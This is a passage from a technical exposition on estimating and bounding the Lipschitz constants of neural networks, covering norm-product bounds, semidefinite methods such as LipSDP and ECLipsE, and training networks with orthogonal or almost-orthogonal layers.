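Multiplying the layers' norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant even for a small network such as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.

Suppose we increase a positive input x by a small amount δ. The first matrix turns this change into (δ, −δ), which has length √2 δ. The second neuron is off because its input −x is negative, so only (δ, 0) remains, with length δ. The second matrix turns (δ, 0) into δ, though it amplifies vectors in the direction (1, 1) by √2. The product of the norms therefore overestimates the change in the output by a factor of √2 because a neuron is off, and by another factor of √2 because the remaining change is not in the direction that the second matrix amplifies most.

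If we change the sign of one weight, so that the second matrix is (1, −1), the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The norms and the true constant stay the same, but the first matrix now sends every input change in the direction that the second amplifies most. The slope would be 2 if both neurons could be on together, but they never are, so all the slack comes from the activations. Misalignment alone can also cause slack, as it did for the pair of matrices in the first section.

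The semidefinite program in the next section treats the two layers together and gives exactly 1 for |x|.

### How the slack grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much a typical activation layer adds to the slack. Let u be the direction in which one matrix sends its most amplified input, and v the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. If neuron i has slope σᵢ, the component of the signal that arrives in direction v is

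σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + … + σₙuₙvₙ.

The sum is largest when the slopes are 1 where uᵢvᵢ is positive and 0 elsewhere. If u and v are random unit vectors, this maximum tends to 1/π, about 0.32, as the number of neurons grows. The norm-product bound uses 1 instead, so it is too high by a factor of about π for every activation layer. A network with five layers of weights has four activation layers, which makes the factor π⁴, or about 97. This estimate assumes that the directions are independent and that each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, which need not be true of a trained network.

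They also trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer to reproduce a smooth random surface. With only two inputs, they could approximate the true constant closely by evaluating the gradient on a fine grid. They compared this estimate with the norm-product bound and with their own bound, SeqLip. SeqLip splits each weight matrix between the activation layers before and after it, then finds the worst slopes for each activation layer separately.

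| Layers | Norm-product bound | SeqLip bound | Largest gradient on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The norm-product bound is about 5 times too high with four layers and more than 1,100 times too high with ten. SeqLip removes part of the excess, but it still multiplies one factor per activation layer and allows combinations of slopes that no input produces. For a version of AlexNet with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, the product was 36 million and SeqLip's estimate was 5.5 million.

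### The difficulty of computing the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even for a network that adds up n neurons, each computing ReLU(hᵢᵀx) for some vector hᵢ. The network's gradient at x is the sum of the vectors hᵢ whose neurons are on. If the n vectors are linearly independent, any subset of the neurons can be exactly the ones that are on for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors. The longest sum may leave some vectors out. For example, (2, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (1, 1), which is shorter than (2, 0). There are 2ⁿ subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum amounts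 to maximizing a quadratic function over the corners of a cube, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

The Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network is hard even to approximate. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is hard to determine whether such a network outputs zero for every input. A network that does has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so an algorithm that approximated the constant to within any factor, however large, would also settle this question.

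For a network with few inputs, we could list all its linear pieces and take the steepest. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d), which is 10⁴⁰ for ten inputs, three layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. These results concern worst-case networks, so they do not rule out good bounds for the networks people actually train.

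### Lower bounds from gradients

A lower bound is much easier to obtain. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs) at any input where the network is differentiable. We can compute this norm at many inputs and keep the largest value. The true constant lies between this value and the norm-product bound.

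Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, argue that the true value usually lies near the lower end. For a small classifier with two inputs, the largest norm at the training points was 135.8, and a million points spread over the whole input region raised it only to 144.2, while the norm-product bound was 389.1. They explain that the classifier's output changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and that some training points lie there.

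For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. To check whether the lower bound had missed much steeper regions, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for a smaller network, ResNet18, and blended them with one another. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the product is far too high near realistic images, but the search covered only blends of known images.

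A search can also miss the steepest region of a much simpler network. For the ten-layer network in the table above, Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a randomized search for the largest gradient. It found only 5.8, a third of the value found by searching a grid. A grid is practical for two inputs, but a grid for a 28-by-28 image would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points with ten values per pixel.

*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) improves the search by dividing the input space into regions and sampling more often where earlier samples had large gradients. In the paper's tests, this gave higher values than uniform sampling with the same number of samples, but the result is still a lower bound. It cannot certify a prediction, because an adversarial perturbation may pass through a steep region that the samples missed. For the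 ten-layer network, the true constant is between 17.1 and 2,463, and a certificate has to use the upper bound.

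## Tighter Lipschitz bounds by semidefinite programming

The norm-product bound uses only one property of the activations, that they never enlarge a change. ReLU and most other activations also never reverse the direction of a change. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this second property to compute tighter bounds with a semidefinite program called LipSDP.

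### One hidden layer

Take the network f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where every activation has slopes between 0 and 1. If two network inputs differ by δx, the neurons' inputs differ by δv = W₁δx. If the neurons' outputs then differ by δw, the network's outputs differ by W₂δw.

Each neuron i satisfies the slope inequality from the section on integral quadratic constraints, δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiply it by 2λᵢ, where the weight λᵢ is not negative, and add up the inequalities for all neurons. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix T, the sum is

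2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) ≥ 0.

We want to prove that ‖W₂δw‖² ≤ ρ‖δx‖², which makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound. By the S-procedure, it is enough that

‖W₂δw‖² − ρ‖δx‖² + 2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw) ≤ 0

for all vectors δx and δw. The left side is a quadratic expression in these two vectors, so the condition is an LMI. It requires that the matrix with block rows

(−ρI, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T)

have no positive eigenvalues. The matrix depends linearly on ρ and on the weights, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest ρ.

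The result is never worse than the norm-product bound. If every weight equals ‖W₂‖², the left side of the condition is at most

‖W₂‖²(2δwᵀW₁δx − ‖δw‖²) − ρ‖δx‖² ≤ ‖W₂‖²‖W₁δx‖² − ρ‖δx‖²,

and ρ = ‖W₂‖²‖W₁‖² makes this nonpositive.

### Two small networks

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the norm-product bound is 2. With both weights equal to 1, the left side of the LipSDP condition is

(δw₁ + δw₂)² − ρδx² + 2δw₁(δx − δw₁) + 2δw₂(−δx − δw₂).

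For ρ = 1 this equals −(δw₁ − δw₂ − δx)², which is never positive. The bound is therefore 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

We can also see this without algebra. If x rises by δ, the first neuron's output rises by between 0 and δ, and the second neuron's output falls by between 0 and δ. Their sum therefore changes by at most δ. The norm-product bound is higher because it allows both outputs to rise.

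The same reasoning gives a looser bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The difference between the two outputs could rise by up to 2δ, and LipSDP gives 2, although the true constant is again 1. The LMI contains the weight matrices but not the biases, so the bound has to hold for every choice of biases. With both biases equal to 1, the network becomes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1.

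Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show that this weakness grows with layer width. They construct ReLU and tanh networks with d hidden neurons in which changing only the biases can move the Lipschitz constant from zero to a multiple of d. A method that ignores the biases must give all these networks the same bound, which has to be at least the largest of their Lipschitz constants.

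### Deeper networks and run times

For a network with more layers, we add a slope inequality for every hidden neuron. Let δwₖ be the difference between the outputs of layer k, with δw₀ = δx. The condition becomes

‖W_K δw_{K−1}‖² − ρ‖δx‖² + Σₖ 2δwₖᵀTₖ(Wₖδwₖ₋₁ − δwₖ) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own weight. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for each layer, which saves time but gives a looser bound.

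Fazlyab and colleagues timed both versions on networks with one hidden layer, using a nine-core computer:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. Bounding a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Splitting makes the bound looser, as multiplying norms layer by layer does, but the result can still be far tighter than the full norm product. For a 100-layer network with random weights, which Fazlyab and colleagues split into six-layer pieces, Kuang and colleagues put the norm product at more than 10²⁰ times the split bound.

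On networks with five hidden layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that these bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, because they lie close to the norm of the matrix product W_K⋯W₁. However, the constant of a ReLU network can be smaller than that norm. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its matrix product is 2. The norm is instead a lower bound on what LipSDP can return, because LipSDP's bound must hold for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, which reduces the network to multiplication by W_K⋯W₁. The slope inequalities alone could therefore tighten these bounds only slightly, but the true constants may be lower.

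They also found lower bounds for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations than for networks trained in the ordinary way.

### An error in the original method

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate. It adds inequalities that link pairs of neurons, based on the fact that all neurons apply the same function φ. For a single input, two neurons with inputs v₁ and v₂ and outputs w₁ and w₂ do satisfy

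(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0,

because this is the slope inequality for φ between the points v₁ and v₂. A Lipschitz bound needs the corresponding inequality for differences between two inputs, with δv₁ − δv₂ and δw₁ − δw₂. That inequality is false.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second neuron's changes from the first's gives 0.5 for the inputs and −1 for the outputs, so the product is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

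The original proof describes each neuron by how its output changes from its starting point. But the two neurons start at different points on the graph of φ, so different functions describe their changes. In the counterexample, the first neuron starts where ReLU is flat and the second where it begins to rise.

The error can produce a false certificate. Pauli and colleagues took the network

tanh(1 − x) − tanh(−1 − x) − 0.5,

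which approximates the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2. Its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same change in input, so δv₁ − δv₂ is zero and the false inequality reduces to −(δw₁ − δw₂)² ≥ 0. This would mean that the two outputs always change by the same amount and that the network's output never changes. The LMI with this inequality accepts any positive ρ, however small.

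With a diagonal T, the condition uses only the slope inequalities of individual neurons, so the proof is valid. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are therefore sound, and the run times and bounds reported above still stand. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that later work uses diagonal weights for this reason.

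### Activations that act on several neurons at once

Some activations link neurons, and we need a different inequality for these. GroupSort divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants often prefer MaxMin to ReLU because it rearranges values without discarding any.

Sorting does not satisfy the slope inequality. If the inputs change from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the sorted outputs change from (1, 2) to (2, 3). The second output rises by 1 although the second input has not changed.

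We could rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs, since the larger of two numbers is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and then apply LipSDP. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that this gives a bound of √2 for a single MaxMin activation, whose true constant is 1. They instead use two facts about sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it does not change the sum of a group. Together these give

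δvᵀTδv − δwᵀTδw ≥ 0,

where the block of T for each group is λI + γ11ᵀ, and 1 is a vector of ones. The weight λ cannot be negative, but γ can have either sign because the sums are equal. For one hidden layer, the LMI then splits into two conditions: neither ρI − W₁ᵀTW₁ nor T − W₂ᵀW₂ may have a negative eigenvalue.

A small example is a network that sorts x and −x and adds the results. Its output is always zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. The new method gives this value, because λ = 0 and γ = 1 satisfy both conditions with ρ = 0, while the norm-product bound is 2.

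Pauli and colleagues compared the methods on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. They also measured the gradient at 200,000 random inputs to get a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Largest sampled gradient | New inequality | LipSDP on the ReLU version | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
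| 8 | 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 | 128 | 536 | 24,271 | no result | 74,167 |

In the networks with five and eight layers, the ReLU version gives a looser bound than multiplying the norms. The new inequality gives a tighter bound in every case, but with 18 layers its bound is still 45 times the largest gradient found.

### Reducing the cost

The matrix in the LMI has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time to solve such a program grows with the cube of the number of activations. The run times of Fazlyab and colleagues roughly fit this, since going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons multiplied the time by seven. Besides splitting the network, researchers have tried three ways to reduce the computation.

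**Chordal sparsity.** Each slope inequality involves only two neighbouring layers, so most blocks of the matrix are zero. A matrix with this pattern has no positive eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices without positive eigenvalues, each covering a few neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace the large LMI with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound stays the same, and the reduction in computation grows with depth. Wide layers still require a lot of computation, because each small matrix covers whole layers.

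**First-order solvers.** LipDiff, a 2024 method, replaces the LMI with a penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue and minimizes the penalized objective with gradient steps. It needs less memory than a standard SDP solver and can run on ordinary machine-learning software. However, ul Abdeen and colleagues note that it still requires eigenvalues of a matrix with a row for every neuron, and the computation this takes also grows cubically. Its bounds were much looser in the comparison below.

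**Layer-by-layer decomposition.** *ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones. To see how, start with the first layer. Since the weighted slope inequality is nonnegative, subtracting it from ‖δx‖² gives

‖δx‖² ≥ ‖δx‖² − 2δwᵀT(W₁δx − δw).

The right side is smallest when δx = W₁ᵀTδw. Substituting this value gives

‖δx‖² ≥ δwᵀM₁δw, with M₁ = 2T − TW₁W₁ᵀT.

The matrix M₁ now contains everything the method needs to know about the first layer. Repeating the step for each later layer gives

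Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀTₖ,

and the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. For the |x| network with T = I, M₁ has every entry equal to 1, so the inequality says directly that (δw₁ + δw₂)² ≤ δx².

If we knew the best weights for all layers, this calculation would give the same bound as LipSDP. ECLipsE chooses the weights one layer at a time, using only the next matrix of the later layers, and does not revise them. Its computation time grows in proportion to depth, but its bounds can be somewhat looser than LipSDP's.

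A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no SDP. It gives all neurons in a layer the same weight, chosen to make the smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ as large as possible. For the |x| network this weight is 1/2, which gives a bound of √2 instead of 1. ECLipsE can handle a convolutional layer only by writing it out as a large dense layer, and it leaves residual networks to future work.

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compared these methods on random networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer. They limited each calculation to 60 minutes.

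| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LipSDP on the whole network | Exceeded the time limit |
| LipSDP on ten-layer pieces | Finished, using three processors in parallel |
| GLipSDP, which exploits the layer structure | No result for 60 layers with more than 60 neurons each |
| LipDiff | Returned values above the norm-product bound |
| ECLipsE | Finished, about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron on pieces |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Took almost no time, but looser than ECLipsE |

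Even the faster methods are much slower than multiplying norms, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also concludes. For some networks, rescaling the weights before multiplying the norms gives part of the same improvement with little computation. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layers' norms but not the network's function. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that gives the smallest product. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling achieved slightly more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time.

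### Bounds within a region

Within a small region, such as all images close to a given one, most activations use only part of their range of slopes. A local Lipschitz bound can therefore be much lower than a global one.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes such a bound for a ball of radius r around a centre. It repeats these steps for each layer:

1. Run the network on the centre to find the input of each neuron there.
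2. Use the matrix M from the previous layer to bound how fast each neuron's input can change. If the bound for a neuron is ℓ, its input stays within ℓr of its value at the centre.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes, α and β, of the activation over that interval.
4. Replace the slope inequality with (δw − αδv)(βδv − δw) ≥ 0, choose the layer's weights and compute the next M.

A ReLU has slope exactly 1 if its input stays positive and exactly 0 if its input stays negative. Only ReLUs whose input can change sign keep the full range from 0 to 1. For a tanh neuron with an input between 1 and 2, the range of slopes shrinks from 0–1 to 0.07–0.42. A narrower range can tighten the best bound that the LMI allows and never loosens it, because it rules out some of the changes that the wider range permits.

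The first step also uses the biases, which the global LMI does not use. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so both slopes are known exactly and the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the bound shrinks with the region on a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer. The norm-product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre had norm 0.0015. The most accurate version of their bound fell sharply when the radius reached 1/25 and approached 0.0015 at smaller radii. The bound was nearly exact at those radii, because the local Lipschitz constant cannot be lower than the gradient's norm at the centre.

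In tests on larger random networks, with a region of radius 1, the local bound was more than 10⁷ times lower than the bound from LipSDP-Neuron applied to ten-layer pieces for one 40-layer network, and more than 10⁹ times lower for one 60-layer network. The outputs of these two networks happened to be almost constant within the region. The LipSDP bounds also hold globally, not just within the region, so these factors do not measure how loose they were.

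The improvement was smaller for a trained network. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients, the local bounds guaranteed an unchanged prediction over distances that were on average 6.14 times larger than the norm-product bound allowed. The local bounds must be calculated separately for each image. When the region is large, the local bound is close to the global one, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method such as ECLipsE.

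### Exact computation

Exact methods search for the steepest piece of a ReLU network instead of bounding all pieces together. Each pattern of on and off neurons reduces the network to a single matrix, whose spectral norm is easy to compute. However, n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

The simplest approach is to try every pattern. Pauli and colleagues did this for MaxMin networks with one hidden layer, where a pattern specifies the order of each pair. With 32 neurons there are 16 pairs and 65,536 patterns, and the largest norm was 37.75, compared with 38.55 from their SDP. With 64 neurons there are about 4.3 billion patterns, and they report no result. The search gives only an upper bound, because it includes patterns that no input produces.

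A mixed-integer program excludes activation patterns that no input can produce. It represents each neuron's state by a binary variable and adds constraints that tie the states to an actual input. A solver then searches for the input with the largest gradient, ruling out many patterns at once. Linear objectives work for norms such as the largest change in any coordinate, but the Euclidean norm leads to a harder quadratic program.

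Branch and bound divides the input region into parts and computes an upper bound on the gradient norm in each. It discards a part if its bound is lower than a gradient norm already found elsewhere, and otherwise divides it again. Stopping the search early saves time, and the largest remaining upper bound is still valid, though it may be less tight.

Kuang and colleagues class both approaches as exponential-time. Neither approach has a fixed size limit, because the difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons can change state within the region. Exact analysis can therefore be easy for a large network around one image, if few neurons switch there, but infeasible for a much smaller network over the whole input space. If the region is so small that no neuron switches, the network is linear on it and the exact constant can be found by computing a single spectral norm.

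## Training networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. It does not limit the network's Lipschitz constant, and a steep function may fit those examples best. The bounds in the last two sections describe a finished network and do not make it less steep. To get a small bound, we can choose it before training and search only among networks that satisfy it. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for doing this by whether they place the constraint in the loss, the weights, or the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).

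Most designs stack 1-Lipschitz layers, so the norm-product bound is 1 at any depth. Choosing 1 loses no generality, because multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by L gives a network with bound L.

### Penalties in the loss

The simplest approach adds a penalty for steepness to the loss. Luo and colleagues describe one that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017,

(λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²),

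where a larger λ puts more weight on small spectral norms. Gulrajani and colleagues, in the same year, penalized the length of the network's gradient wherever it differed from 1 at sampled inputs. Neither penalty guarantees a particular bound. We can multiply the layers' norms after training, but the product may turn out to be any number, and a gradient penalty does not constrain the network between the samples.

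Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, have a more specific target. For each weight matrix they add

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I and all its singular values equal 1. If β and the step size are both 1/2, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W with

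W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Brau and colleagues point out that this is also one step of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so repeating it takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. In a Parseval network, however, the rest of the loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and only a few such steps are practical after each update. The weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the bound of 1 holds approximately.

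Pauli and colleagues imposed the LipSDP condition during training, which gives a proved bound. For fixed weights, this condition is an LMI in the multipliers T. During training the weights are also unknown, and the condition contains the product TW₁, so the set of acceptable weights is not convex. Treating Ŵ₁ = TW₁ as the unknown makes the condition linear again, and W₁ = T⁻¹Ŵ₁ recovers the weights. Pauli and colleagues used projections to keep the network inside the acceptable set, while Revay and colleagues used a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit at the edge of the set. Wang and Manchester (2023) report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that both methods become a computational bottleneck at only about 1,000 neurons.

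### Spectral normalization and power iteration

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 to stabilize the training of image generators, divides a layer's weight matrix W by its norm instead of penalizing a large norm. The layer applies W/‖W‖, which has norm 1 for any nonzero W, so the optimizer can update W without constraints.

A full singular value decomposition after every update would take too long, so the method estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration. Start with a vector v of length 1, compute WᵀWv, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. The estimate is ‖Wv‖. For the matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and norm √45 ≈ 6.7082, this gives:

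| Steps | v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.6717 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.7078 |
| 3 | (0.708, 0.706) | 6.7082 |

Each step multiplies the part of v in the direction (1, 1) by 45 and the part in the direction (1, −1) by 5, so the second part shrinks ninefold relative to the first. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are closer together. A step takes only two matrix-vector products, but the estimate approaches the norm from below, so the normalized layer can have a norm slightly above 1. A later section discusses this error.

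Dividing by the norm also shrinks every other singular value. The matrix above has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, which become 1 and 1/3. If ten such layers all shrink the same direction, they reduce a change in that direction by a factor of about 59,000. The network then hardly responds to the change, and the gradients needed for training vanish as well.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix avoids this loss because it preserves the length of every vector. Several formulas turn a free square matrix W into an orthogonal one. With A = W − Wᵀ, they include:

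| Method | Matrix the layer applies | Exactly orthogonal? | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björck | W after repeated steps W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) | In the limit | Two matrix products per step |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | In the limit | One matrix product per term |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Yes | One matrix inverse |
| Polar | W(WᵀW)^(−1/2) | Yes, if W is invertible | One inverse square root |

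The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A, so its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For the 2-by-2 matrix A with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2 arctan(a) in the other direction. This angle is always less than 180 degrees, so the Cayley transform can't produce a half-turn. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that the transform can't produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

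For a dense layer, these formulas add computation only during training, because we can store the final matrix. Convolutions are harder. One option is to apply one of the formulas to the convolution's matrix at each frequency, but the network then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) instead apply the exponential series directly to the image, which takes between 6 and 12 convolutions per layer for every input.

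*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) lists training times for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One pass through the training images took 30 seconds for a Cayley network with 21 million parameters, 52 seconds for an SOC network with 27 million, and 64 seconds for an almost-orthogonal network with 136 million.

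### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL, 2022) needs no inverse or iteration. It rescales the columns of W, applying WT^(−1/2), where T is diagonal and

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ|.

Each diagonal entry of T − WᵀW equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore

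‖WT^(−1/2)x‖² = xᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)x ≤ ‖x‖²,

and the layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz.

How close the result is to orthogonal depends on the columns of W. If W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1/2, AOL turns it into the identity matrix, while spectral normalization turns it into a matrix with entries 1 and 1/4. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), both entries of T are 45, so AOL gives the same result as spectral normalization, with a singular value of 1/3. Prach and Lampert observed that training moves the weights towards the first case, where the columns are orthogonal. Araujo and colleagues partially explain this by proving that, among all diagonal T for which Gershgorin's theorem applies in this way, AOL's choice brings the rescaled matrix closest to orthogonal.

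### Steps along the set of orthogonal matrices

The optimizer can also keep the weights orthogonal without a formula inside the network. It starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes only steps that lead to other orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

An ordinary gradient step does not keep a matrix orthogonal, as the 2-by-2 rotations show. Each rotation corresponds to a point on a circle of radius 1, and a straight step along the tangent leaves the circle. A step of length 0.1 stretches the matrix by a factor of 1.005, and a thousand steps that each stretch it by this factor stretch it by about 145 in total. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that points off the set of orthogonal matrices. It then multiplies the weights by exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ and the size of Δ is proportional to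 the learning rate. In the 2-by-2 case, this moves the point along the circle.

Because the learning rate is around 0.001, Δ is small and a few terms of the exponential series are enough. If ‖Δ‖_F is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. At that limit, each step stretches a 2-by-2 matrix by two parts in ten million, which would add up to 2 percent over 100,000 steps. To stop these errors from accumulating, Hu and colleagues compute a singular value decomposition once per epoch (one pass through the training data) and reset all singular values to 1. This makes the weights orthogonal up to rounding after each reset, and they stay very nearly orthogonal in between. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. A formula like SOC's takes the exponential of a matrix A that may not be small, so it usually needs more terms.

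Hu and colleagues also adapted a stabilizing method that periodically averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I, for example, is zero), so LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier weights and applies half of the accumulated Δ.

No known method of this kind works directly on the filters of a convolution, so LipNeXt does not use them. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter with wrap-around edges, when small compared with the image, preserves the length of every image only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation replaces a fraction of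 the numbers with their absolute values.

A LipNeXt network with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes to train for one epoch on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. BRONet, an earlier design that orthogonalizes convolutions in the frequency domain, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need more precise complex numbers.

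### A layer derived from the slope inequality

The methods so far control the matrices and rely on the activation being 1-Lipschitz. We can get a different kind of layer by including the activation in the derivation, as LipSDP does. Consider

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is diagonal and invertible. Araujo and colleagues prove that h is 1-Lipschitz whenever T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues.

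To prove this, compare two inputs that differ by δx. The neurons' inputs differ by δv = Wᵀδx, and we write δw for the difference between their outputs. The layer's output then changes by δx − 2WT⁻¹δw, which has squared length

‖δx‖² − 4δvᵀT⁻¹δw + 4δwᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹δw.

By the condition on T, replacing WᵀW with T in the last term can only make that term larger. It becomes 4δwᵀT⁻¹δw, so the squared length is at most

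‖δx‖² − 4 Σᵢ δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ)/Tᵢ.

The condition also makes every Tᵢ positive. The slope inequality makes δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) nonnegative, so the whole expression is at most ‖δx‖². The numbers 4/Tᵢ are the S-procedure weights. A formula gives them here, whereas LipSDP has to search for its weights with a solver.

With a single neuron, W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes

x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|,

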